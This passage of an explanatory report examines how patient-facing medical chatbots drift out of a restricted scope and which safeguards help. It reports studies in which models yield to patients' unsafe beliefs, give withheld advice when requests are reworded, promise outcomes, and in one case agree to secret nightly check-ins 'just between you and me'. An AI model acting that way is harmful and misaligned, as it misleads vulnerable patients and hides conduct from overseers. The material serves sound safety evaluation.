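Some of the disagreement comes from the product's design. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), an analysis of patient support chatbots under EU device law, argues that even small conversational design choices can turn general well-being information into patient-specific advice. Its questions include how directly a reply can guide what the user does, whether the chatbot volunteers information, and how it handles health details that users disclose unprompted. Ruth's assistant could answer a question about angina from a fixed page, without using anything she has said. Raters would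 then have little to disagree about, but the answer would be less useful to her.

### Automated raters and the checker's accuracy

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Vedadi and colleagues also had a language model score the consultations. Its scores favoured g-AMIE over the clinicians more strongly than the human raters' scores did. This is not surprising, because the automated rater and g-AMIE's checker both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The checker screened each g-AMIE reply before it reached the patient and tried to remove anything it identified as advice, while the clinicians' messages were not filtered this way. A rater built on the same model is likely to miss many of the things the checker missed.

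An organisation that uses automated scoring should at least use a different model from the one in its assistant, and have people score a sample of the same conversations. The automated rater's results agreed with the human ones on red-flag coverage, but that task leaves much less to interpretation because the rater looked for specific questions on a list.

The checker's published accuracy, 95.96% on the turns that the students had labelled, may also overstate how well it would work in practice. Vedadi and colleagues built the reference labels from the two students who agreed with each other most, over 90% of the time, so the test probably contained fewer hard cases than a real conversation would. They also tuned the checker's instructions on the same dialogues, although they left the 11 sample replies out of the test. The dialogues came from the unrestricted AMIE, which gave advice openly,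 whereas a model instructed not to give advice will produce subtler breaches.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most turns in a medical interview are questions. If one turn in ten contains advice, a checker whose only errors were approving such turns could reach 95.96% accuracy while missing 40% of them. Sensitivity and specificity would be much more informative.

### What physicians did with the withheld diagnoses

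The study also tested the physician's review. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed the notes and draft messages from all three groups without knowing who had written them.

Reviewers approved the message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the same share as for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and in 80% of the physicians' cases. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study, but the time saving is only approximate because it compares two separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes.

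The reviewed cases were better when g-AMIE had done the interview. Independent raters approved of the overall quality in 68.3% of them, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0% for the physicians. This advantage came from g-AMIE's work, and the review added little to it. In an automated comparison, g-AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the same two groups. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in only 4 of 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases. They thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly in 43.3%, and that g-AMIE had not collected enough information in the remaining 6.7%.

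Factors other than bad judgement could explain this. A note that starts out very good has more room to get worse than to improve, and edits to the clinicians' notes generally did improve the diagnoses. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not phone the patient or call an ambulance, options that several of them wanted. Many of their edits also added warnings or corrected facts, neither of which improves a list of diagnoses. They consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which occurred at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the physicians. In one case, g-AMIE failed to account for a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked gallbladder inflammation too low.

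Still, the result complicates the usual case for restricting scope. If patients wait for a diagnosis so that a physician can improve it, physicians should improve it more often than they did here. The stronger justification is that a licensed professional takes responsibility for the answer and can catch the occasional serious omission, such as the missing warning in Amy's case. A health service could get much of that benefit by asking reviewers to focus on urgency, safety advice and factual errors, and to change the list of diagnoses only for a specific reason.

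### When the only safeguard is an instruction

Many organisations will write a restriction into the assistant's instructions without building a checker. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested something close to this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay within the kind of decision support that the FDA does not regulate as a device, and gave them one or several examples of acceptable answers. They then wrote as a clinician asking for advice on a patient whose condition changed during the conversation. They ran every combination of inputs five times because the models' answers varied.

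In an interview in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman explains that both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings despite the instructions, most often in emergencies. For a probable cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could reasonably do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested an intravenous line, both of which are jobs for trained staff.

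The emergency result is less damning than it first appears, because under the FDA's approach to time-critical decisions, almost any specific and useful answer about a cardiac arrest would count as device-like. A model that refused to suggest calling an ambulance would have followed the instruction more closely but given a much worse answer. Weissman himself thinks regulators should consider treating advice for bystanders differently from advice for clinicians, since many of the models' suggestions matched what a bystander should do.

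The results outside emergencies are harder to excuse. A short rule with a few examples did not keep either model within its limits. Unlike in a patient intake, though, the user was a clinician who asked for advice outright, and the rule concerned a product's legal status, which is a more abstract idea than "do not name a disease". Both models are also now old, and newer ones may follow such rules more closely. Models also overstep narrow roles outside medicine. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) found that models given such roles failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions on average, though these are far easier to recognise than a disguised request for a diagnosis.

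Weissman says it is very hard to get language models to "stay focused" and suspects that authorising them for general decision support would be easier than confining them to one approved use. That may be right for a tool that advises doctors, but general authorisation would not help a health service that restricts its tool because no licensed person has seen the patient.

Together with the g-AMIE study, this evidence favours adding a checker but doesn't prove that one works. The two studies used different models, rules and users, so the checker is only one of several possible reasons for g-AMIE's better result.

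### Assistants already in use

Evidence from real patients comes mostly from companies that run the assistants. Included Health, an American company that provides virtual care and helps its members find treatment, piloted an assistant based on GPT-4 with half of its patients in summer 2025. The assistant sorts each question as standard, high-risk or emergency. It answers routine questions, and riskier ones go to human staff. The company trained this sorting system on 200 earlier patient chats.

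During a pilot of Included Health's AI assistant, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist reviewed every clinical interaction daily for seven weeks. According to the company's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance*, 96% of the responses were clinically accurate, and none resulted in a diagnosis or left a safety risk unaddressed. The system classified and routed 80% of queries appropriately. The guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, but the company says the assistant still directed those patients to suitable care without individualized diagnosis or treatment. Included Health also announced that the pilot cut unnecessary hand-overs of standard-risk questions by 65%.

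This is the company's account of its own product, although the medical journal *NEJM Catalyst* published the underlying paper in July 2026. The patients were real, and the review covered every conversation, which is much better than sampling a few. But the company's summary does not give the number of conversations, and a count of zero is stronger evidence when there are more of them. Zero diagnoses in 300 conversations would put the true rate below about 1%, while zero in 30,000 would put it below about 0.01%.

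"No diagnosis" is also a looser standard than g-AMIE's, because an assistant could meet it and still tell a patient to stop taking a tablet or to ask for a scan. The 80% figure means the system misclassified or misrouted one query in five. The summary doesn't include how many of these were urgent questions treated as routine, so we can't judge much about safety from the total.

Independent tests of deployed assistants could answer some of these questions. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health assistants with simulated users: one that supports hearing health in South Africa, one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one that screens people in India for a breathing exercise programme. A language model played the users, whose personas and problems local experts had checked against real conversations. Over more than 5,000 turns, these users gave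 vague or misspelled answers, mixed languages and asked for things outside the assistant's role. For instance, they asked the hearing assistant for a diagnosis and asked it about home remedies and a skin rash.

The method tests the product that patients actually use, through the same WhatsApp number, and a clinician can run it without a programmer. It is not fully independent, because Mittal and Mundhra work for the company that makes the testing system and several of their co-authors belong to the organisations behind the assistants. The team also revised the assistants' instructions and the scoring criteria after each of two to four rounds. That is a sensible way to repair a product, but a score from the last round would partly reflect how well the team had fixed known failures. A buyer would want a test on scenarios that nobody had used for repairs.

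Their most serious finding was that assistants withdrew correct emergency advice when users played down their symptoms. In one case, an assistant agreed with a user 32 weeks pregnant that reduced movement of the baby "can be normal". A rater looking for named diseases would find nothing wrong with that reply, but under the Ontario court's reasoning it comes close to communicating a diagnosis.

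## How does an assistant drift out of scope during a conversation?

In scope drift, an assistant's replies move from inside the permitted scope to outside it over several turns. Mittal and colleagues saw this when WhatsApp assistants withdrew their emergency advice, which a test of single questions would not have caught. Each step can look reasonable to someone who reads only the last two messages.

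An assistant can drift out of scope in at least six ways, and one conversation can combine several. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that were not told to stay within a restricted scope, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a well-built intake assistant would fail. They do help show which messages cause failures and when.

### The patient asks again

Ruth's assistant has told her that a clinician should see her within the hour. She replies that she had the same tightness last winter and it went away by itself, so surely this can wait until Monday. The assistant answers that she could rest and keep an eye on it, since it passed last time. Nothing in her message shows that tonight's tightness is harmless, but the assistant has lowered its recommendation and implied that she isn't seriously ill.

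Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested this kind of pressure with 600 scripted dialogues. Each dialogue has five patient messages built around an unsafe belief, such as that stroke symptoms can wait. They ran the dialogues on 20 model configurations under four sets of instructions, producing 48,000 conversations.

| Patient's message | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
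| 2. Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3. Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4. Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5. Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave the safe answer when first asked, so they had the medical knowledge. Unsafe agreement rose most after the second message, which is the kind Ruth sent. The apparent drop after the third message is misleading, because 46.3% of those replies were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe. In 86.8% of conversations, the model agreed to something unsafe at least once. Models did worst at triage, failing at least once in 91.0% of conversations where patients resisted seeking care for their symptoms, compared with 82.1% where patients wanted medication or treatment.

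Most of the models were open, many of them small. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest failure rate, at 50.3% of conversations. A language model judged every reply and counted it as unsafe if it supported the belief, even if it also included warnings. That standard is strict but sensible, since a patient who wants to stay at home will probably remember the permission better than the warning.

Newer models do better, but they still give in to pressure from patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any clinical facts. Across nine models, the patient's belief became the model's leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the belief was close to the correct answer, this happened in 10.7% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A patient who expressed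 doubt without naming any condition changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one, so the models were partly reacting to disagreement itself.

A restricted assistant's list of possible diagnoses can change under pressure even if the assistant keeps it hidden. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations where the patient's belief was close but wrong, mostly to a condition the patient had not suggested. If something similar happened in Ruth's case, the assistant could rate her case as less urgent or send the clinician a misleading draft without writing any out-of-scope replies, so a reviewer who checked the transcript only for breaches would miss the problem.

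### The request comes back in another form

Ruth asks whether to skip tonight's blood pressure tablet, and the assistant says the clinician will have to answer that. She then asks what doctors usually tell people in her situation. The assistant replies that they often advise leaving out a dose until someone has checked the patient's blood pressure, which gives her the advice it had just withheld. She could also have got it by asking about an imaginary patient or a neighbour with the same symptoms.

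In August, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) published a test of this route in *TAF-MED*, using 500 three-turn scenarios that physicians reviewed. In the first message, the user describes a serious problem, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. In two follow-ups, the user pursues the same aim in another form, such as a general educational question, a hypothetical case or a question about somebody else. The follow-ups stay the same whatever the model answers.

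Jamil and Schmitt ran the scenarios on eight models, producing 4,000 conversations. They counted a reply as unsafe if it advanced the user's plan, for instance by confirming a drug, giving a dose or suggesting a substitute. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. The models gave at least one unsafe reply in 71.6% of conversations.

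Their main measure of drift is the *collapse rate*, the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later contain an unsafe one. It was 61.4% overall. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%. After a safe first reply, models gave unsafe guidance in response to 79.9% of follow-up questions that brought in what other people do or receive, 75.5% of educational questions, and 21.5% of questions about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. The pharmacy figure may be lower because the purpose of such a question is more obvious.

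Educational questions are particularly difficult for a restricted assistant because it is normally allowed to give general health information. A checker that is given only the latest question and reply could easily approve "Doctors often advise leaving out a dose", because Ruth's question about her own tablet came one message earlier.

The collapse rate is a useful measure of persistence, but it excludes conversations in which the first reply is already unsafe. Llama 4 Maverick had a slightly lower collapse rate than DeepSeek v4 Pro (79.5% against 81.9%), but its first reply was unsafe in 55.0% of conversations. Across all conversations, Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe guidance in 90.6% and DeepSeek v4 Pro in 86.6%. A buyer should therefore also ask for the first-turn and overall rates of unsafe guidance.

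Jamil and Schmitt gave the models no instructions of their own and did not test a deployed restricted tool. The models could therefore drift only from whatever caution their developers had trained into them, not from an assigned scope. GPT-4o scored all 12,000 replies. Two physicians also scored 400 of the conversations and found a collapse rate of 60.1%, compared with GPT-4o's 54.7%, so the automated scoring probably made the models look a little safer than they were.

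### Reassurance hardens into a guarantee

Ruth writes that she lives alone and is frightened. The assistant says that this must be worrying and that she did the right thing by getting in touch. She asks whether she will be all right, and it tells her that she is in good hands. When she asks it to promise that nothing will happen tonight, it replies, "You're going to be fine." The assistant has given her a prognosis without naming a disease, test or treatment, and she now has a reason not to call an ambulance if the tightness gets worse.

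*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, January 2026) reports a stress test of mental health conversations. GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. In one version the patient followed a fixed script of gradually rising pressure, and in the other the patient adapted each message to exploit weaknesses in the model's last reply. Each conversation stopped at the model's first breach, such as making an absolute guarantee, acting as a professional, becoming the patient's main support, endorsing harmful beliefs or giving direct medical advice.

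The two versions led to almost the same share of breaches, 87.3% with the fixed script and 88% with the adaptive patient. But the first breach came sooner with the adaptive patient, after a mean of 4.64 turns compared with 9.21 for the script. A short scripted test could therefore pass a model that would fail within five messages when a distressed person targeted its weak points.

Guarantees made up 56.5% of all breaches with the script and 48.5% with the adaptive patient. Direct medical advice was much rarer, usually under 15% for a given type of patient. A filter built to catch diagnoses and treatments would therefore miss most breaches. In one conversation, a man who had recently stopped drinking persuaded Gemini-2.5-Flash to act as his private sponsor, with nightly check-ins that would stay "just between you and me".

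Mean time to breach can be misleading because it leaves out conversations without a breach. With the fixed script, Grok-3's mean was 8.69 turns and DeepSeek-Chat's was 9.14, which makes Grok-3 look slightly weaker. But Grok-3 breached in 78% of conversations and DeepSeek-Chat in 98%. If each conversation without a breach counts as 20 turns, the averages become about 11.2 for Grok-3 and 9.4 for DeepSeek-Chat, and the order reverses. Plotting the share of conversations still without a breach after each turn would be better still.

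Like Jamil and Schmitt, Cheng and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than a deployed restricted tool, and relied mainly on automated scoring. GPT-5.2 wrote the patient profiles and the criteria for a breach, played the patients and judged the replies. The researchers checked conversations from 20 of the 50 profiles by hand, but using one model in all these roles could easily produce patients who push towards the failures it is good at recognising.

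### A summary turns into an interpretation

At the end of the interview, the assistant reads back what Ruth has told it. She feels pressure in the middle of her chest on the stairs, it eases when she sits down, and she takes a tablet for blood pressure. She asks for a shorter version to send to her daughter, and the assistant writes that she has "exertional chest pain with cardiac risk factors". Each fact came from Ruth, but the assistant combined them the way a doctor would to describe suspected angina. Her daughter will probably look up the phrase and find "angina" within a minute.

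This kind of drift is hard to prevent because an intake assistant has to summarise, and to decide which facts belong together and which to leave out. Those decisions depend on some idea of what is wrong with the patient. g-AMIE, for example, turned a recorded number into an opinion just by remarking that a patient's blood pressure was "fine for now".

Work on premature diagnosis suggests that models are more likely to interpret some facts than others. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,035 medical cases piece by piece to 11 models and told them to wait until they had enough information before choosing a diagnosis. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75.0% of the time when these results appeared at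 turn 2, but only 13.9% of the time when they appeared in the middle and 8.3% when they appeared at the end.

Early answers were also less accurate. On one set of exam questions, GPT-5-mini's first answer was correct in 76.5% of cases, and its answer after seeing everything was correct in 94.8%. The models often corrected themselves as they received more facts, but a patient who has read the first answer may not wait for the corrected one. If Ruth typed in a blood test result halfway through the interview and the assistant commented on it immediately, it would breach its scope when it was most likely to be wrong.

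The experiment tested whether models could wait to diagnose, which is easier than declining altogether. The question was in the conversation from the start, and the models were allowed to answer it eventually. An intake assistant is never allowed to answer, but Ruth's question similarly stays in the conversation.

### Earlier replies become commitments

Early on, Ruth mentions that she carried heavy boxes on Friday, and the assistant remarks that this would leave anyone sore. Ten messages later, after describing what happens on the stairs, she writes, "So it's the boxes, like you said." The assistant agrees that the lifting would fit. Its first remark was little more than politeness, but a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a careless remark can shape its later replies.

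In the conversations that Jamil and Schmitt collected, the second reply was unsafe 53.7% of the time after a safe first reply and 88% of the time after any other. This difference is consistent with early mistakes leading to later ones, but it doesn't prove it, because some models and scenarios were more likely to fail from the beginning.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. It simulated users whose requirements build up or change over a conversation, and judged whether the model's final reply took all of them into account. In scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, the researchers gave the first model the second model's conversation up to the final reply. The first model then failed in 60.4% of cases. Models given their own earlier conversation again never changed their result.

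The assistant's own words were only part of the cause. When Chen and colleagues transferred only the user's messages and let the model write its own replies, it still failed in 54.2% of cases. Those users had been reacting to a failing model, and their messages steered the next model in the same direction. Successful conversations also influenced the models that took them over. Models that had previously failed passed in 62.5% of these cases. A firm and clear start should therefore help a restricted assistant, though few of these scenarios were about health.

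Models seem to abandon a refusal more easily than an answer. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and suggested one new wrong answer per turn. In one test, the correct answer was available from the start. In the other, every option was wrong and the right response was "none of the above". On questions based on the American medical licensing exam, models kept the correct answer to the end in 41.0% of cases on average, but kept "none of the above" in 25.0%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 89.8% and 69.5%.

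Guo and colleagues also calculate how far each rate fell compared with showing all the options at once. Those comparisons are doubtful for "none of the above", because the published starting figures are identical to the ones for correct answers. The final rates avoid this problem, but they still don't measure the kind of refusal that matters for Ruth, since a model that picks "none of the above" is judging the options rather than declining to judge. The model is in a similar position, though, because it has no answer of its own to offer while the user keeps suggesting possibilities.

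### The original instruction loses influence

In her second message, Ruth asks what the assistant thinks is wrong, and it declines to say. Forty messages later, she has told it about her symptoms, her late husband's bypass operation and her daughter's worries. She casually asks again, and the assistant says it sounds like angina. She hasn't argued with it or disguised her question. The instruction not to diagnose is still there, but it is now a few lines at the top of a long text about chest pain.

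The common view is that this kind of drift accumulates without limit because models lose information as the conversation grows, each small error feeds into the next reply, and nothing corrects the drift. If so, any assistant would eventually leave its scope, and the only remedy would be to keep conversations short.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue against this view. They measured drift by comparing a model's probabilities for each next word with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for following the original goal. The measure, called KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user kept asking for something more casual. In another, models played shop or airline customers who had to stick to a given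 goal.

Drift fluctuated around a steady level in both tasks instead of growing turn after turn. Dongre and colleagues model the expected change in drift from one turn to the next as *a* + *b* × *D*, where *D* is the current drift. If *b* is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above a steady level of −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below. For the smaller of two Llama models in the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a steady level of about 20.4.

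Restating the goal partway through also helped in the customer task, where reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and a language model rated the replies as better aligned with the customer's goal. Results were less consistent in the rewriting task, where the steady level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

The evidence is enough to reject the idea that drift must always grow, but it doesn't show that models correct themselves. For the larger Llama model, *b* was −1.05 without reminders. When *b* is close to −1, drift at the next turn barely depends on drift at this one, so a model that stayed a fixed distance from the reference at every turn, plus some noise, would produce much the same numbers. The runs were also short, the models were small by current standards, and a bullet-point rule is much easier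 to follow than a rule against comforting a frightened patient.

Other experiments suggest that instructions and reminders have limited effect. Joy and Farhan found that telling models not to give in to the patient reduced the share of conversations with a failure from 92.9% to 77.8%. The average number of replies before the first failure rose from 1.63 to 2.41, so the instruction mostly delayed failures. Chen and colleagues tested explicit tracking of the user's requirements, running summaries and self-correction on 200 scenarios. Some models gained several percentage points from particular methods, but no method improved the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

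The two views disagree less than they seem to, because they are often about different quantities. Average drift can level off, and individual conversations can recover. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply returned to a safe reply at the third turn. But a safe reply doesn't undo an earlier bad one (Ruth has already read the word angina), so the chance that a patient has received at least one bad reply can't fall as the conversation continues.

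### How much of the failure comes from the conversation itself

An assistant may fail late in a conversation because it has drifted, or because the request is hard to handle however the user makes it. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues took 320 combinations of model and scenario that had consistently failed in conversation, and put all the user's facts, limits and the final request into a single prompt. Exactly half then passed. As a check, they did the same with combinations that had consistently passed.

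| What the model had to do | Failures that passed as a single prompt | Passes that still passed as a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of several changing constraints | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Satisfy constraints that conflict | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Put a fixed rule above a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Notice that a request has outgrown the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Notice that the original plan no longer makes sense | 1.6% | 13.6% |

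For the first two kinds of task, the conversation format was the main problem, since models could usually complete the task when given everything in a single prompt. The last kind was hard in either format. Most of the combinations that passed in conversation failed as a single prompt, so the conversation may even have helped.

The fourth kind is called "Scope Creep" in the benchmark, but it has nothing to do with an assistant's permitted role. In one example, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees gradually adds deliveries, catering and an online shop to a plan. A restricted health assistant is probably closest to the third kind, because it has to put a fixed rule above what the patient wants. Slightly more than half the failures of that kind disappeared in a single prompt. Only 27 of the benchmark's 490 scenarios concern health, so this is a rough indication at best.

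A developer could make the same comparison with transcripts in which the assistant went outside its scope. If the assistant also names angina when it receives all of Ruth's messages at once, the model or its instructions can't handle the request, regardless of the conversation's length. If it names angina only at the end of the full exchange, the way the conversation unfolded caused the breach, and single-question tests will never find the problem.

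### What a small risk per reply adds up to

If each reply independently has a 0.5% chance of breaching the scope, the chance of at least one breach in 20 replies is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. That is close to the 10% of consultations in which g-AMIE breached its scope.

Two of the tests above show that real replies are not independent. The table lists the observed share of conversations that had at least one unsafe reply, alongside two estimates of that share calculated from the published rates. The first estimate applies the opening reply's failure rate to every turn. The second uses the actual rate at each turn but treats the turns as independent.

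| Test | Estimate from the first reply | Estimate from each turn's rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamil and Schmitt, three turns | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Joy and Farhan, five turns | 26% | 98% | 87% |

The first estimate is too low because the risk rises sharply when a patient repeats or rewords a request. In the test by Joy and Farhan, it rose tenfold between the first and second replies. Suppose Ruth's assistant has a 0.5% risk of a breach on each of 15 ordinary replies and a 5% risk on each of five replies to repeated or reworded requests. The chance of at least one breach is then about 28%, roughly three times what it would be if all 20 replies carried a 0.5% risk.

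The second estimate is too high because failures cluster in the same conversations. Among the conversations that started safely in the test by Jamil and Schmitt, 53.7% failed at the second turn, but only 17% of the remaining ones failed at the third. The wording of the follow-ups may explain some of the drop, but the model was probably also harder to push out of scope in the conversations that stayed safe. Differences between models don't explain all the clustering. For Grok 4.3 alone, the failure rates at each turn imply that 44% of conversations would have failed if the turns were independent, but 35.6% did.

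Clustering lowers the share of conversations with a breach, but it concentrates the risk on fewer patients. Suppose 19 patients in 20 never push for out-of-scope advice and never receive it, while the twentieth pushes throughout and faces a 10% risk of a breach at each reply. The average risk per reply is still 0.5%. Over 20 replies, 4.4% of all conversations contain a breach, compared with 9.5% if every patient faced the average risk. But 88% of the patients who push receive at least one out-of-scope reply, and they may well be the most frightened or the most ill.

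## Which safeguards keep an assistant in scope, and what do they cost?

Assistants give out-of-scope replies mostly to patients who push for them, so a safeguard has to withstand that pressure and still leave the assistant useful to everyone else. The table lists six safeguards, ordered roughly by how much they let the model decide. The last two columns are partly inferred, because no study discussed here compared all six on the same patients.

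| Safeguard | What the model still decides | Drift it should stop | Drift it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | Everything it writes | Casual, unprompted advice | Pressure and reworded requests |
| Instruction repeated during the conversation | Everything it writes | Fading of the original instruction | Requests disguised as general questions |
| Reply checker | The first draft of each reply | Named diagnoses and treatments | Reassurance, and advice that depends on earlier messages |
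| Fixed clinical protocol | How to phrase questions and read answers | Patients arguing the urgency down | Remarks around the questions |
| Approved wording | When to use it | Promises and slips at sensitive moments | Moments the model fails to recognise |
| Clinician review before release | The whole interview | Wrong final advice | Anything the patient has already read |

### Instructions and reminders

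An instruction costs almost nothing to add. Jamil and Schmitt found unsafe guidance in 71.6% of conversations, and it came from models without an instruction. But in Joy and Farhan's test, an instruction to resist pressure mostly delayed the failures.

Repeating the instruction helps somewhat, as Dongre and colleagues found with reminders at fixed turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder. Four models played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, while a panel of models rated how strongly the student still showed the symptoms. Restating the student's full description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Drift fell by 87% when a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the target and wrote a short corrective note on whatever had drifted.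 No method eliminated drift, and intervening only after signs of drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

A health assistant could use the same method. After it twice told Ruth that she would be fine, a monitor could insert a note telling it to stop predicting outcomes. But the 87% probably overstates how well the method works, because the monitor wrote its notes from the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift. Also, the student was talking to a neutral friend who, unlike Ruth, had no reason to push the other speaker out of character.

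### What a reply checker costs

A reply checker such as g-AMIE's can catch a breach that an instruction failed to prevent, but it also flags some harmless replies. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, it would alter at least one reply in about a third of harmless 20-reply conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

A 2% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *PGuard* (2026) describes a general safety filter whose versions stopped between 2.32% and 2.80% of harmless replies in real text traffic. At those rates, the filter would stop at least one harmless reply in 37% to 43% of 20-reply conversations if the errors were independent. Filtering medical advice is harder, because nearly every reply screened is about medicine. False alarms probably cluster around certain patients and topics, though, so fewer conversations would be interrupted, but some would be interrupted repeatedly.

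Most of the checker's flags will also be wrong. Suppose 0.5% of replies breach the scope, and the checker catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. In 1,000 replies, it would catch an average of 4.5 breaches and flag about 20 harmless replies, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Even so, it would reduce the share of 20-reply conversations in which a breach reaches the patient from 9.5% to about 1%. This tradeoff is good if a false alarm only makes a sentence stiffer, but very bad if it deletes a warning.

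Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make a checker's mistakes easier to trace. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled on four rules for mental-health chatbots, including one that a reply must never give a dose for a medicine it names. A language model answers 15 factual questions about each exchange, and a text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers. Fixed rules then turn these 16 answers into a verdict.

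The researchers compared this rule-based checker with the same model judging replies directly. The checker raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of cases without a violation, compared with 28.4% for the direct judge, and each missed 2 of 13 violations. The direct judge also failed 55 of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911 for lacking a crisis resource. The same model found the resource in 54 of those 55 when it answered the list of factual questions instead. A developer can trace such an error much more easily when the checker records each fact separately.

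Many of the rule-based checker's interventions happened because it assumed the worst whenever a fact was unclear. On 500 borderline health questions, it blocked 80 replies, added a referral line to 364 and left only 56 unchanged. Treating unclear facts as harmless would have cut the blocked replies to 24, while sending every unclear case to a person would have diverted 431 of the 500. Lyu and colleagues say the checker is not ready for users.

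### Protocols and approved wording

A fixed protocol takes the triage decision away from the model, much as NHS Pathways takes it away from the health advisor. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 read a nurse's intake note and chose one of 314 telephone triage guidelines. The model then answered each of the guideline's questions true or false, and a rule selected the level of care attached to the most urgent question answered "true". On 566 written cases, this method was correct 95% of the time, compared with 47% when the model chose the level of care itself.

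The guidelines' publisher wrote those cases, each to test one particular question, so the 95% shows mainly that a model can follow a protocol. On two outside sets of cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked details the guidelines needed, and the system could not ask for them. If a rule sets the urgency, Ruth's claim that this can wait until Monday shouldn't change it, but the experiment didn't test that because it had no patient who could argue with the system.

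Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a version that does converse. Their system picks one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, and the model phrases each question and interprets the reply. It handled 99.1% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably, but its first choice of flowchart was right for only 84.7% of 2,000 opening statements. Opening statements that combined related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, were a common cause of confusion.

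If a patient answers ten questions and the errors are independent, the system gets through all ten without a mistake about 91% of the time. The figure drops to about 77% when the choice of flowchart is included. Some of the remaining patients would still reach the right level of care, since two flowcharts can both end in a trip to hospital. Surprisingly, the system confidently misread short answers more often (1.9%) than longer, more descriptive ones (0.35%), so it may help to ask patients for a few more words.

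A protocol controls the decision, but the model can still add a remark to a question. "Does it spread to your jaw, as angina often does?" follows the flowchart but strongly suggests to Ruth that she has angina. To prevent this, the software can replace the model's sentence with approved wording that clinicians wrote in advance. When Ruth asks for a promise that nothing will happen tonight, the software could send, "I can't tell you how tonight will go. If the pain comes back and doesn't go away, call 999."

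Little direct evidence supports approved wording. The replacement messages in Lyu and colleagues' checker were placeholders that nobody evaluated. Their text search does show that software can confirm a fixed phrase or number is present without a model's judgement, which is a practical advantage. The drawback is repetition. By the third identical reply, Ruth may reasonably decide that nobody is listening, so the software should offer to connect her with a person before then.

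### Clinician review and the AMIE clinic study

In g-AMIE, a physician approves the final message, but by then the patient has already read every reply in the interview, so review can't undo a diagnosis the assistant gave along the way. Review can improve the final message, and reviewers in the study by Vedadi and colleagues often added tests or a more urgent level of care. It also takes clinicians' time. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), existing tools of this kind often make approval the bottleneck.

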